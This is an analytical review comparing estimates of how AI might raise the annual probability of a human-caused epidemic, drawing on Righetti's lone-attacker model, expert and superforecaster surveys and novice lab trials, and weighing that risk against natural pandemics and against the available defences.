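Trials can show whether AI makes people better at biology, but not how much more likely it makes an epidemic. Researchers have estimated this by modelling lone attackers and by surveying experts and forecasters. Their central estimates of the annual probability of an epidemic started by people are 0.1 to 0.3 percent without a further advance in AI and 0.6 to 1.5 percent with one. The estimates cover different kinds of epidemic and assume different advances, and much of the increase comes from judgements that nobody can check yet.

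### A model of lone attackers

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) pointed out that information is only one of the things an attacker needs, and that no detailed model connected better information to real-world harm. Righetti built such a model in 2025. It covers attacks by one to five people that lead to an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and it multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = people × ability × not stopped × intent × spread × deaths

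"People" is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. "Ability" is the share of them who could produce a known virus in a working laboratory. "Not stopped" is the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. "Intent" is the share who would make an attempt in a given year. "Spread" is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and "deaths" is the number of people that epidemic would kill.

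The first four quantities vary widely with training, so the model uses separate estimates for three groups. The last row of this table is the product of the rounded values above it.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Ability | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Not stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
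| Intent, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

The total is 0.0087 attacks a year, or about one every 115 years. If one attack in five grows into an epidemic, the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.17 percent. The detailed tables in the report use slightly lower values for some inputs, and those give the published figure of 0.15 percent. (The report's summary table labels the 67 and 33 percent as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the detailed estimates make clear that they are success rates.)

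Fewer than one in a thousand people in the model are trained biologists, but they carry out about 70 percent of the attacks. On these numbers, the main concern today among lone attackers is insiders, like the suspected sender of the anthrax letters, rather than amateurs.

### Measured inputs and judged inputs

Only two of the six quantities are supported by much data. To estimate the number of people, Righetti starts from American records of about 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 relevant bachelor's degrees a year, adjusts for age and wealth, and scales the result up to the world. His range for trained biologists still runs from 40,000 to 400,000.

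He estimates deaths from the history of natural epidemics, because nobody has ever deliberately started one in the way he models. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduces this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so the average depends heavily on events that have hardly ever happened.

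The other four inputs are mostly judgement, and experts disagree strongly about ability. In one earlier exercise, 12 experts gave novices a 0 to 5 percent chance of success and highly skilled people 55 to 75 percent. A later survey implied about 1 percent for graduates and 11 percent for trained biologists. Righetti's figures of 1 and 20 percent are a compromise.

He also assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles, so of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8 percent a year. The surveyed experts put a graduate's chance of success at 0.8 percent after three months and 7 percent after a year. Together, these estimates imply that most successes would come from people who keep going for at least a year. An AI system would therefore have to speed up the work a great deal to change the outcome for the many who quit early.

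To estimate how many people would get past the other obstacles, Righetti uses the success rates of crimes mostly unrelated to biology. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded, but only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the target. In a database of terrorist plots, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought a biological agent obtained one. He then reasonably raises his estimate, because someone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be more capable than the average plotter.

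Intent is the hardest factor to estimate. Counting past plotters who might have wanted an epidemic gives about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Assuming that attempts are as common as American attempts to assassinate a president gives about ten times as many. Some of the surveyed forecasters estimated as many as 100 per million for trained biologists. Righetti thinks roughly 22,000 biologists are capable of an attack, so that rate would mean about two attacks a year, which the historical record clearly rules out. He suspects that some forecasters misread the question.

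But the public record could also understate how many people want to attack. It shows about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, yet some of the specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend to use ricin. If they are right about ricin, counts of known plots may miss most would-be attackers.

His estimate of a one-in-five chance that an attack would spread is based largely on private conversations with experts, and he withholds the details because they could help an attacker. The survey answers on a closely related question formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so almost nobody's answer was near the average.

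### Why the reported deaths don't match the inputs

The model's central value for deaths in an epidemic is 2.5 million. Multiplying that by 0.15 percent gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000.

The mismatch comes from multiplying a median probability by a toll of 2.5 million, which is close to an average. The product is neither the median nor the average number of deaths. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each with its own value for every input, and reported the median result. His 90 percent range for deaths per epidemic is 0.1 million to 10 million. If those values follow a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail and which he uses for several inputs, their median is 1 million and their average is about 2.7 million. Using the median toll gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is closer to 2,000.

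The average would be more useful than the median for comparing dangers. Someone who gives equal weight to two models, one with 100 expected deaths a year and one with 10,000, should plan for about 5,000. The published 90 percent range for deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year. If that range is also lognormal, the average is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. The average annual probability would be about 0.35 percent, compared with a median of 0.15 percent. These conversions are rough, but they show that the headline figures understate the risk implied by the model's uncertainty.

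### What the model assumes about AI

The main scenario assumes that, in a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to produce influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It also assumes that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's earlier study.

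Righetti uses this to raise the input for ability from 20 to 40 percent for trained biologists, from 1 to 11 percent for graduates, and from 0.1 to 1 percent for everyone else. He also doubles the input for intent in the last two groups, reasoning that more people will try something if they expect it to work.

| | Today | If AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
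| Annual probability of an epidemic (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | about 1% (0.15–13%) |
| Deaths per year (90% range) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely want to attack. With the rounded inputs, trained biologists' share of attacks falls from about 70 percent to 18 percent, while graduates' share rises from 23 to 63 percent. This is the clearest argument in the literature for worrying about AI and amateurs in particular.

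Nearly half of the increase comes from doubling intent. With the rounded inputs, the annual probability rises from 0.17 to 1.4 percent, but only to 0.8 percent if intent stays the same. The doubling is plausible, but no test of an AI system can confirm it. Intent and ability also reinforce each other. In the model, deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' ability rises, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises, to one per million. If both rise, deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

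A second scenario adds AI that can help identify new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. The annual probability rises only a little further, to 1.3 percent, but deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because the assumed death toll of each epidemic is four times as high.

All of these figures assume no new safeguards, so they are not predictions. They also leave out larger groups, states, accidents and attacks with anything that doesn't spread, so Righetti suggests treating them as a lower bound for the total risk from AI at that level. He values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that they would justify targeted safeguards but not an overreaction.

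Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Although the medians agreed, the reviewers disagreed a lot, and on several inputs the 90 percent ranges of individual reviewers didn't overlap.

### The 2025 survey

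The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate a broader risk, the chance that a human-caused epidemic, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

The median expert in the survey put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. The experts then estimated how the risk would change if AI had each of 13 possible abilities by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5 percent. Some other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the institute reports similar results for the superforecasters.

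Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. Within months, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. AI had probably also gained another of the abilities, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

It is probably too simple to take the experts' answers literally and conclude that the risk has been 1.5 percent a year ever since. Someone who expects AI to pass a test in the 2030s is likely to imagine a system that is far better at everything else as well. When a model passes the test years early, the danger may have arrived early or the test may have been easier than it looked, and the survey results don't show which.

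The experts' median estimate was 1.25 percent in a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to produce live influenza virus, slightly lower than their estimate for a good score on a written test. This is odd, because success in a laboratory should be much stronger evidence of danger than success on paper. The difference is small enough to be noise, but the experts evidently didn't distinguish much between the two results.

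The median estimate fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent in a scenario where AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This almost cancels the increase from AI. But the scenario also required the leading models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the protections. Developers in 2026 still release capable models for anyone to download. The 0.4 percent estimate therefore depends on a policy that governments have not adopted.

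### How a real result changed the forecasts

Before the results of the summer 2025 laboratory trial of novices came out, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2 percent did.

| Group | Forecast with AI | Forecast with internet only |
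|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn.

So forecasters had been too slow to expect high test scores and too quick to expect AI to help with laboratory work. These opposite errors make it hard to correct for a general bias towards alarm or complacency. They suggest that a forecast based on written tests needs a separate estimate of how well that knowledge carries over to practical work.

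The same people had put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent, using a slightly wider definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. After they learned the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

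This small change was probably right, despite the large surprise. The trial tested only novices using models from one summer, while the forecasts were for 2028 and also covered accidents, trained attackers and states.

The first of these two surveys is also a rough check on the 1.5 percent from 2025. AI had already matched the virologists on the test when the survey took place, yet the median forecast was still 0.3 percent. The panels differed, and the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report how many forecasters knew about the test result. Still, the low forecast suggests that people may not change their minds as much as they say they would.

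The forecasters also estimated the annual risk for different possible results of a future trial with newer models. Their median was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7 percent if a quarter did, and 1.3 percent if half did. Each additional 10 percentage points of success added about 0.2 points to the annual risk. In Righetti's model, a 10-point rise in graduates' success comes with an increase of 0.9 points, more than four times as much. Some of the gap arises because he uses a lower minimum death toll and a harder laboratory task, and also assumes help with planning. But his model also makes the risk more sensitive to laboratory skill than most forecasters think it is.

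| Source | Assumed advance in AI | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of lone attackers | 10 points more graduates succeed, and better plans | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Reviewers of the model | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 2025 survey, experts | Matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 2025 survey, experts | Half of non-experts can produce influenza virus | 0.3% | 1.25% |
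| Survey about the novice trial | A quarter of novices with AI succeed, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Survey about the novice trial | Half of novices with AI succeed | 0.3% | 1.3% |

After seeing the result, the forecasters expected little change soon. They predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Judging by their earlier answers, 11 percent would correspond to an annual risk of about 0.4 percent. The forecasts for 2026 were close together, with the middle half between 6 and 7.5 percent, even though one participant's success or failure changes the trial's result by 1.3 points.

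### Older and newer forecasts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended just before ChatGPT was released, so its forecasts are mainly of historical interest. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 14 experts on biological risk. In the survey after the tournament, the biological experts put the chance that a pathogen would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 1.01 percent, about 84 times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.012 percent.

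Williams gives several reasons for caution about the higher figure. Only seven of the biological experts answered the final survey, and they were probably more worried than most of their colleagues, because the organisers had recruited partly through groups that study existential risk. The two groups also gave fairly similar answers about laboratory escapes and biological weapons. If they agreed on these main routes to disaster, the 84-fold gap between their overall estimates is hard to explain, unless some people had not connected their overall estimate to their answers about those routes.

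The participants had little historical data to start from. Most counted only attacks that had killed enough people to meet the question's threshold, which gave a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons. The exception was attacks by states that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Forecasters who included failed attempts or suspected escapes started from a higher number, and no rule could settle which approach was right.

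The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, so their later record doesn't settle the disagreement either.

Newer forecasts tend to cover AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2050 was 1 percent if AI progressed slowly and 5 percent if it progressed rapidly. The survey had no question about how much of this risk comes from biology. For smaller disasters, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often expected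 cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and less often expected people to deliberately use AI as a weapon.

AI experts give much higher figures when the question is broader. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 of them assessed 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, and "weapons & cyberattacks" stayed above 10 percent even with practical safeguards. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2.1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. But the figure can't be compared with a forecast of epidemics, because a catastrophe could mean either more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a costly enough cyberattack would count.

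The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page shows another high estimate. In late 2025, its forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030, or about 1.8 percent a year. Such an event could be a disease of animals or crops that harms no people directly, and the page doesn't show how the forecasters divided the risk.

### How far to trust forecasts of rare events

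Ten years of observation would not settle which of these estimates is right. The chance of a decade without an epidemic is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate, but it could happen under either.

People also find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. In the first survey about the novice trial, a quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk of a large outbreak at 0.005 percent or less (once in 20,000 years), and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more (once a century). Most people have no experience that would help them choose between the two. The median of 0.3 percent is the middle of a wide range of estimates, so it does not reflect a consensus.

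The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it would otherwise be. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey and used it for several of his inputs. His reviewers read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers, and the superforecasters among them came from the same survey. He accepts that reading the draft may have anchored them to his estimates, but thinks the better-informed answers were worth that risk. Anchoring may also explain why the forecasters in the follow-up moved closer together, since they saw one another's forecasts as well as the trial result. The trial result gave them a reason to change their view of novices, but little reason to agree about accidents or states.

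The conditions in these forecasts are also easier to test than to apply to real attackers. The 2025 trial is the closest anyone has come to testing Righetti's laboratory threshold, a gain of 10 percentage points. The upper end of the trial's 95 percent confidence interval was 7 points, so AI models from mid-2025 probably fell short. Even if a newer AI model passed, his scenario would not necessarily follow, because a real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory and avoid arrest. Righetti tries to correct for this by estimating attackers' persistence and the obstacles outside the laboratory, but those estimates are among the least certain parts of his model.

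The numbers are still worth keeping, because without them two people can agree that a risk is "serious" when one means once a decade and the other means once in 10,000 years. The model is probably most useful for showing which assumptions matter, such as whether better AI would lead more people to attempt an attack, and least useful for estimating the exact level of risk.

Forecasters can at least test their judgement on more common events. The Biosecurity Forecasting Group's *Join our next forecasting round* announced a tournament for the summer of 2026 with 25 questions about outbreaks, including case counts for measles, cholera and bird flu. An AI model will compete alongside the people, and a public source will settle each question. The scores should show who can predict the course of an outbreak, but those forecasters may not be good at estimating how many people want to start one.

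## Where the greater danger lies: the arguments compared

Published estimates suggest that natural pandemics kill far more people in an average year than laboratory accidents or attacks do. But the average alone isn't enough to determine which danger is greater, because a different source may be capable of causing the worst pandemic or may be growing fastest.

### The estimates on one scale

The table's figures for natural outbreaks come from Madhav and colleagues, those for lone attackers from Righetti, and those for all human causes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. The accident figures come from Gryphon Scientific's work and the two pandemics of disputed origin.

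| Source of risk | Annual probability | Size of event | Expected deaths per year | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural respiratory pandemics | 6.3% | At least 1 million deaths | 2.5 million | None given; the record suggests 190,000 to 4.2 million | Long record and a simulation, but critics dispute the average |
| Natural haemorrhagic fevers | 8% (sub-Saharan Africa) | At least 10,000 deaths | 26,000 | None given | Simulation informed by few large outbreaks |
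| Accidents in research on potentially pandemic influenza | 0.008–0.4% | 4 million to 80 million deaths | No central estimate | 320–320,000 | Several uncertain steps multiplied together |
| All research-related pandemics since 1950 | 1.2–2.5% | The 1977 influenza and COVID-19 | 56,000, if COVID-19 had a 20% chance of coming from research | 2,500–269,000 | Two disputed cases |
| Lone attackers today | 0.15% | Over 10,000 deaths | 2,000 | 146–35,000 | Mostly judgement |
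| Lone attackers, if AI helps with laboratory work and planning | About 1% | Over 10,000 deaths | 14,000 | 1,200–305,000 | Judgement about a hypothetical advance |
| The same, if AI also helps discover pathogens | 1.3% | Over 10,000 deaths | 52,000 | 4,000–985,000 | Judgement about a larger hypothetical advance |
| All human causes | 0.3%, or 1.5% with stronger AI | Over 100,000 deaths | Not estimated | Not estimated | Expert opinion |
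| Organised groups and states | Not estimated separately | | | | Known programmes, but no agreed rate |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some deaths several times. The three rows for lone attackers are alternatives, and the row for all human causes includes lone attackers as well as accidents, groups and states. Madhav and colleagues left accidents and attacks out of their model, but their estimate for coronaviruses may still be too high if COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Even then, influenza alone accounts for 1.6 million of the 2.5 million deaths.

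The largest estimate in the table, the 2.5 million for natural pandemics, also has the best evidence behind it. Natural pandemics have killed millions of people within living memory, while the estimates for attackers concern a kind of epidemic that has never happened. But the 2.5 million is less certain than it looks. Madhav and colleagues gave no range for it because the only one they could calculate reflects random variation between simulations and would look far too precise.

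The row for groups and states is the biggest gap. According to the 2026 US intelligence assessment, which Axios quotes, China, North Korea and Russia probably still have the knowledge and ability to make and use biological weapons. Righetti cites estimates that the Soviet programme cost about $35 billion, while Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on all its weapons of mass destruction. A state could evidently do much more than a lone attacker, but we can't infer from this how often a state would use such weapons or lose control of them.

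Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a well-known figure, a 12 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. It doesn't fit on this scale because the survey behind it also counts costly cyberattacks that kill nobody.

### How far the gap can shrink

Natural respiratory pandemics would kill about 180 times as many people in an average year as lone attackers with help from AI (2.5 million compared with 14,000). This ratio overstates the gap, because the 2.5 million is an average and the 14,000 is a median.

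If his estimates follow a lognormal curve, the range is enough to work out the average:

σ = ln(305,000 / 1,200) / 3.29 ≈ 1.68

average = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 14,000 × 4.1 ≈ 58,000

Here σ measures how widely the estimates spread, and 3.29 is the width of a 90 percent range in standard deviations. The fit isn't perfect. A lognormal curve with this range would have a median of about 19,000 and an average of 79,000. Natural pandemics would then kill between 32 and 43 times as many people as AI-aided lone attackers.

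| Human-caused deaths in the comparison | Deaths per year | Natural deaths for each one |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning, median | 14,000 | 180 |
| The same, average | 58,000–79,000 | 32–43 |
| The same, top of the range | 305,000 | 8 |
| AI also helps discover pathogens, median | 52,000 | 48 |
| The same, average | 211,000–255,000 | 10–12 |
| The same, top of the range | 985,000 | 2.5 |
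| All human causes at 1.5% a year, 2.5 million deaths per epidemic | 37,500 | 67 |
| All human causes at 1.5% a year, 20 million deaths per epidemic | 300,000 | 8 |

The last two rows roughly add groups, states and accidents. The survey didn't ask for an average death toll, so one row uses Righetti's 2.5 million and the other uses the toll of COVID-19. At 1.5 percent a year, human-caused epidemics would have to kill an average of about 167 million people each to match the natural average. That is more than the roughly 140 million the 1918 influenza would kill in today's population. However, the 1.5 percent is also a median, and a few experts with much higher estimates would raise the average.

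All but the last two rows assume that AI has reached abilities Righetti treated as hypothetical, and that nobody has introduced new safeguards. For lone attackers without help from such AI, his median of 2,000 deaths a year gives a ratio of 1,250, and the corresponding average of about 8,000 gives a ratio of a little over 300.

A lower natural estimate would shrink the gap more than most of these changes. Respiratory pandemics since 1921 have killed about 190,000 people a year after adjusting for population, only two to three times the average for AI-aided attackers. But that period starts just after the 1918 influenza. If a pandemic as deadly as that one happens once a century, it alone adds an average of 1.4 million deaths a year.

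So natural pandemics probably still kill the most people on average, by a factor closer to tens than hundreds if AI gives lone attackers this much help. The order would reverse only if several pessimistic assumptions held at once.

### The case that nature remains the main danger

The historical record is the best reason to worry most about natural pandemics. Influenza pandemics have killed millions of people, while known attacks by amateurs and small groups have killed about 50 since 1960. Natural pandemics also require no motive, money or skill, and deterrence and arrests can't prevent them.

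COVID-19 complicates this argument. It accounts for about three quarters of the deaths from respiratory pandemics since 1921, after adjusting for population. If it came from research, research caused roughly three times as many of these deaths as nature did. But nature caused far more if the count starts in 1918. The record therefore clearly shows nature to be the greater danger only if COVID-19 had a natural origin or something like the 1918 influenza could happen again, and at least one of these is very likely.

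The difficulty of laboratory work is another reason to think natural pandemics are the greater danger. Animal viruses reach people without anyone's help, but an attacker has to do physical work that a chatbot can only describe. Biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Axios that AI can't get around the need for physical checks. Kaelber (2026) writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that people using AI will still need essential supplies from the biology industry to manufacture viruses.

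This barrier is real, but it does less to stop people who have already crossed it. In Righetti's model, 89,000 people could carry out an attack today, though most would never want to. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the physical bottlenecks important but weakening. Ashish Jha, the former White House COVID-19 coordinator, accepts that the barriers are high, but asks how likely it is that nobody will get past them in the next five years, given how many people now work in the field. His question is a good one, but most of those people are trying to cure diseases, and one of them could succeed at something dangerous without carrying out an attack.

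### Whether a virus can be both deadly and contagious

Many biologists think nature also limits how bad a virus can be. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina describes a trade-off in which viruses are typically either highly lethal or highly contagious. Ebola can kill up to 90 percent of patients but needs close contact to spread, while measles is the most contagious virus known and kills a much smaller share.

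Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on a computer, goes further. Quoted in Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, he argues that there is no good reason to think AI could combine the lethality of bird flu with the contagiousness of seasonal flu, because the basic science doesn't exist and AI would need extensive experiments to produce it.

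The total death toll depends on both properties:

deaths = people infected × share of them who die

A hypothetical virus that infects 10,000 people and kills half of them causes 5,000 deaths, while one that infects 4 billion and kills 0.5 percent causes 20 million. The deadliest pandemic might therefore come from a virus of moderate lethality. Wilke thinks COVID-19 was close to the combination of spread and lethality that causes the most deaths, and doubts that a designed virus could do more damage.

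The historical record doesn't support a ceiling that low. The 1918 influenza would kill about seven times as many people today as COVID-19 did. Smallpox was both contagious and very deadly. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that it killed 5 to 8 million Aztecs between 1519 and 1520. The Aztecs had no immunity to smallpox, but people wouldn't have immunity to a new virus either.

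The trade-off is also only a tendency among viruses that evolved, and not every possible virus has to follow it. Natural selection favors viruses that spread, and evolution usually changes them a little at a time. Transformer points out that engineers could make many changes at once. Experts it interviewed doubted that even the best virologists could produce a highly lethal and contagious virus today, but Manheim didn't know how far away that was. Jetelina likewise thinks the trade-off is very hard but not impossible to overcome.

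The trade-off is a fairly good argument against confident predictions that AI will soon design a virus capable of ending civilisation. It does little to rule out a virus as bad as COVID-19, which would kill millions. Wilke expects no attack on that scale for at least a few decades, but this forecast depends on how hard the work is, because natural pandemics have already shown that such viruses can exist.

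### The case that people could cause the worst pandemics

An attacker who wants mass death has a reason to reject mild pathogens, whereas nobody chooses the pathogens that cause natural epidemics. If attackers can act on that preference, the epidemics they start should be deadlier on average than natural ones. Righetti's estimate, whose death tolls come largely from natural epidemics, would then be too low.

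Righetti considers this objection and sees an effect in each direction. Attackers might settle for what they can manage instead of what would do the most harm, but their intent to harm makes the least severe outcomes less likely. Forecasters in the 2025 survey, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the natural record implies. Intent may therefore reduce the chance of mild epidemics more than it raises the chance of extreme ones. Intent is also irrelevant to accidents, and very few attackers in the historical record wanted mass death.

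An attacker can also release a pathogen in several places at once, or try again if the first release fails, whereas a natural outbreak that dies out is over. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the interviewer notes that deliberate release at several sites is a large part of what worries the biologist Kevin Esvelt. Righetti's rough estimates suggest that even unlimited releases would raise the chance of starting an epidemic only from about 16 to 20 percent, because most of the failures he expects come from pathogens that can't sustain an epidemic however often they are released. Each attempt would also give the police another chance to stop the attacker.

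The most persuasive part of this case is that the record is slow to reflect the risk from new abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual probability of a human-caused pandemic starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every three years. After twelve years it would be 1.6 percent, but there would still be about a 96 percent chance that no such pandemic had occurred. If none had, the record would look the same as if the risk had stayed at 0.1 percent.

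Some abilities are growing quickly. Kaelber reports that, for one common kind of task, about one in a thousand designed proteins worked as intended in 2022 and about half did in 2025. A small team can therefore do work that once needed a large one. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI strengthens attackers faster than defenders because physical defences can't improve as fast as software.

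That comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the software side of attack against the physical side of defence. Attackers need laboratories too, and defenders can use AI to design vaccines. Having more people who are able to attack doesn't mean there will be proportionally more attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, yet attacks remain extremely rare. The record of past attacks is therefore much better evidence about people's motives than about what they could do with the newest tools.

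### Three questions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. Someone can believe without contradiction that nature kills the most people on average, that engineered pathogens could cause the worst pandemic, and that AI-aided attacks are the fastest-growing danger.

The first of these beliefs has the best support. For the worst outcomes, there is little evidence except forecasts. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biological experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median 0.85 percent chance that a natural pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, while superforecasters gave a median of 1 percent. The experts put the chance for an engineered pathogen at 3 percent, about three and a half times as high as their figure for a natural one.

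Even under these forecasts, engineered pathogens would not kill more people per year on average than natural ones. A 3 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.039 percent a year. If each catastrophe killed 800 million people, the minimum to count as one today, the expected toll would be about 310,000 deaths a year. That is more than 20 times Righetti's 14,000 but only an eighth of the natural average of 2.5 million. For these catastrophes alone to match that average, each would have to kill about 6.4 billion people.

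The tournament experts were a small group that probably worried more than most of their colleagues, and superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than the experts did for risks other than natural pathogens. It is reasonable to think that people could cause the worst pandemic, but the evidence is mostly expert opinion. Because extinction would also prevent all future lives, someone who cares especially about human survival may still give the small chance of it more weight than the average death toll suggests.

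The risk from AI-aided attacks grows more in proportional terms. The annual probability in Righetti's main scenario rises sevenfold, whereas the fastest growth that Madhav and colleagues tested for natural risk was 5 percent a year. In absolute terms, natural risk could grow more. One year of 5 percent growth would add 125,000 expected natural deaths a year, about ten times the 12,000 that AI adds in Righetti's scenario.

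Rapid growth can still matter more in the end. Two more sevenfold increases would raise the toll from 14,000 deaths a year to about 690,000, and a third would take it past the natural average. Nobody knows whether such increases will happen. The number of skilled people can't grow forever, and governments and companies would probably respond. But anyone planning defences that take ten years to build has to consider how the risk may change as well as its current size.

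### Defences against every source and against one

Some defences work whatever caused the outbreak, and others only prevent one kind from starting.

| Defence | Natural outbreaks | Laboratory accidents | Attacks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Officials have to act on the warning |
| Vaccines and drugs | Yes | Yes | Often | They take time to develop and produce |
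| Clean air and respirators | If airborne | If airborne | If airborne | People need them before the outbreak grows |
| Laboratory safety | No | Yes | A little, by making theft harder | It depends on every laboratory |
| Checks on DNA orders | No | Hardly | Some | They depend on sellers taking part |
| AI safeguards | No | Hardly | Some | They don't control every model |

General defences have a large advantage over AI safeguards because natural pandemics kill so many people. If better detection, vaccines and clean air reduced pandemic deaths by 1 percent, they would save about 25,000 people a year from natural respiratory pandemics alone. A perfect AI safeguard would prevent the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's main scenario, or perhaps 50,000 to 70,000 if the estimate uses averages instead of medians. General defences would prevent as many deaths as even the higher estimate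 if they cut natural pandemic deaths by about 3 percent.

But this ignores cost, so it doesn't show that general defences are the better investment. If, to use invented costs, the general programme cost $10 billion a year and the AI safeguard $100 million, the programme would save 2,500 lives per billion dollars and the safeguard, on the lower estimate, 120,000. A cheap measure against a small risk can save more lives per dollar than an expensive one against a large risk. Righetti compares targeted AI safeguards with compulsory seatbelts, which made cars safer without banning them.

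How much to spend on general defences also depends on the average rate of natural pandemics, which is disputed. Madhav and colleagues note that disease surveillance and new ways of making vaccines might bring only modest returns if severe pandemics come once a century, but could be very cost-effective if they come more often.

Manheim told Transformer that the great majority of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) similarly sets out a programme of technologies meant to prevent pandemics whatever their source. American policy has partly run counter to this approach. In 2025 the government laid off nearly a quarter of its health department's staff, according to Transformer. The department told Axios in August 2026 that the country was still fully equipped to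 respond to emerging threats.

Measures against one source can stop an outbreak before anyone falls ill, an advantage that average deaths don't show. Better laboratory safety is the obvious response to accidents, and AI safeguards would do almost nothing about them. Checks on DNA orders make it harder for an attacker to get physical materials, which a chatbot's advice can't replace. In early 2026 two US senators introduced a bill to require these checks. The experts in the 2025 survey expected the checks and AI safeguards together to cancel most of the added risk from AI, but only if developers also kept their leading models off the open internet.

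### Kaelber's argument and its critics

Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University who designs viruses for medical use, makes the best-developed case for putting general defences first. He thinks AI can already help moderately skilled people change existing viruses in harmful ways, but can't invent wholly new ones. He therefore expects the danger in the near future to resemble that from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes. He argues that the main defence is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, though he would add a few measures specific to AI.

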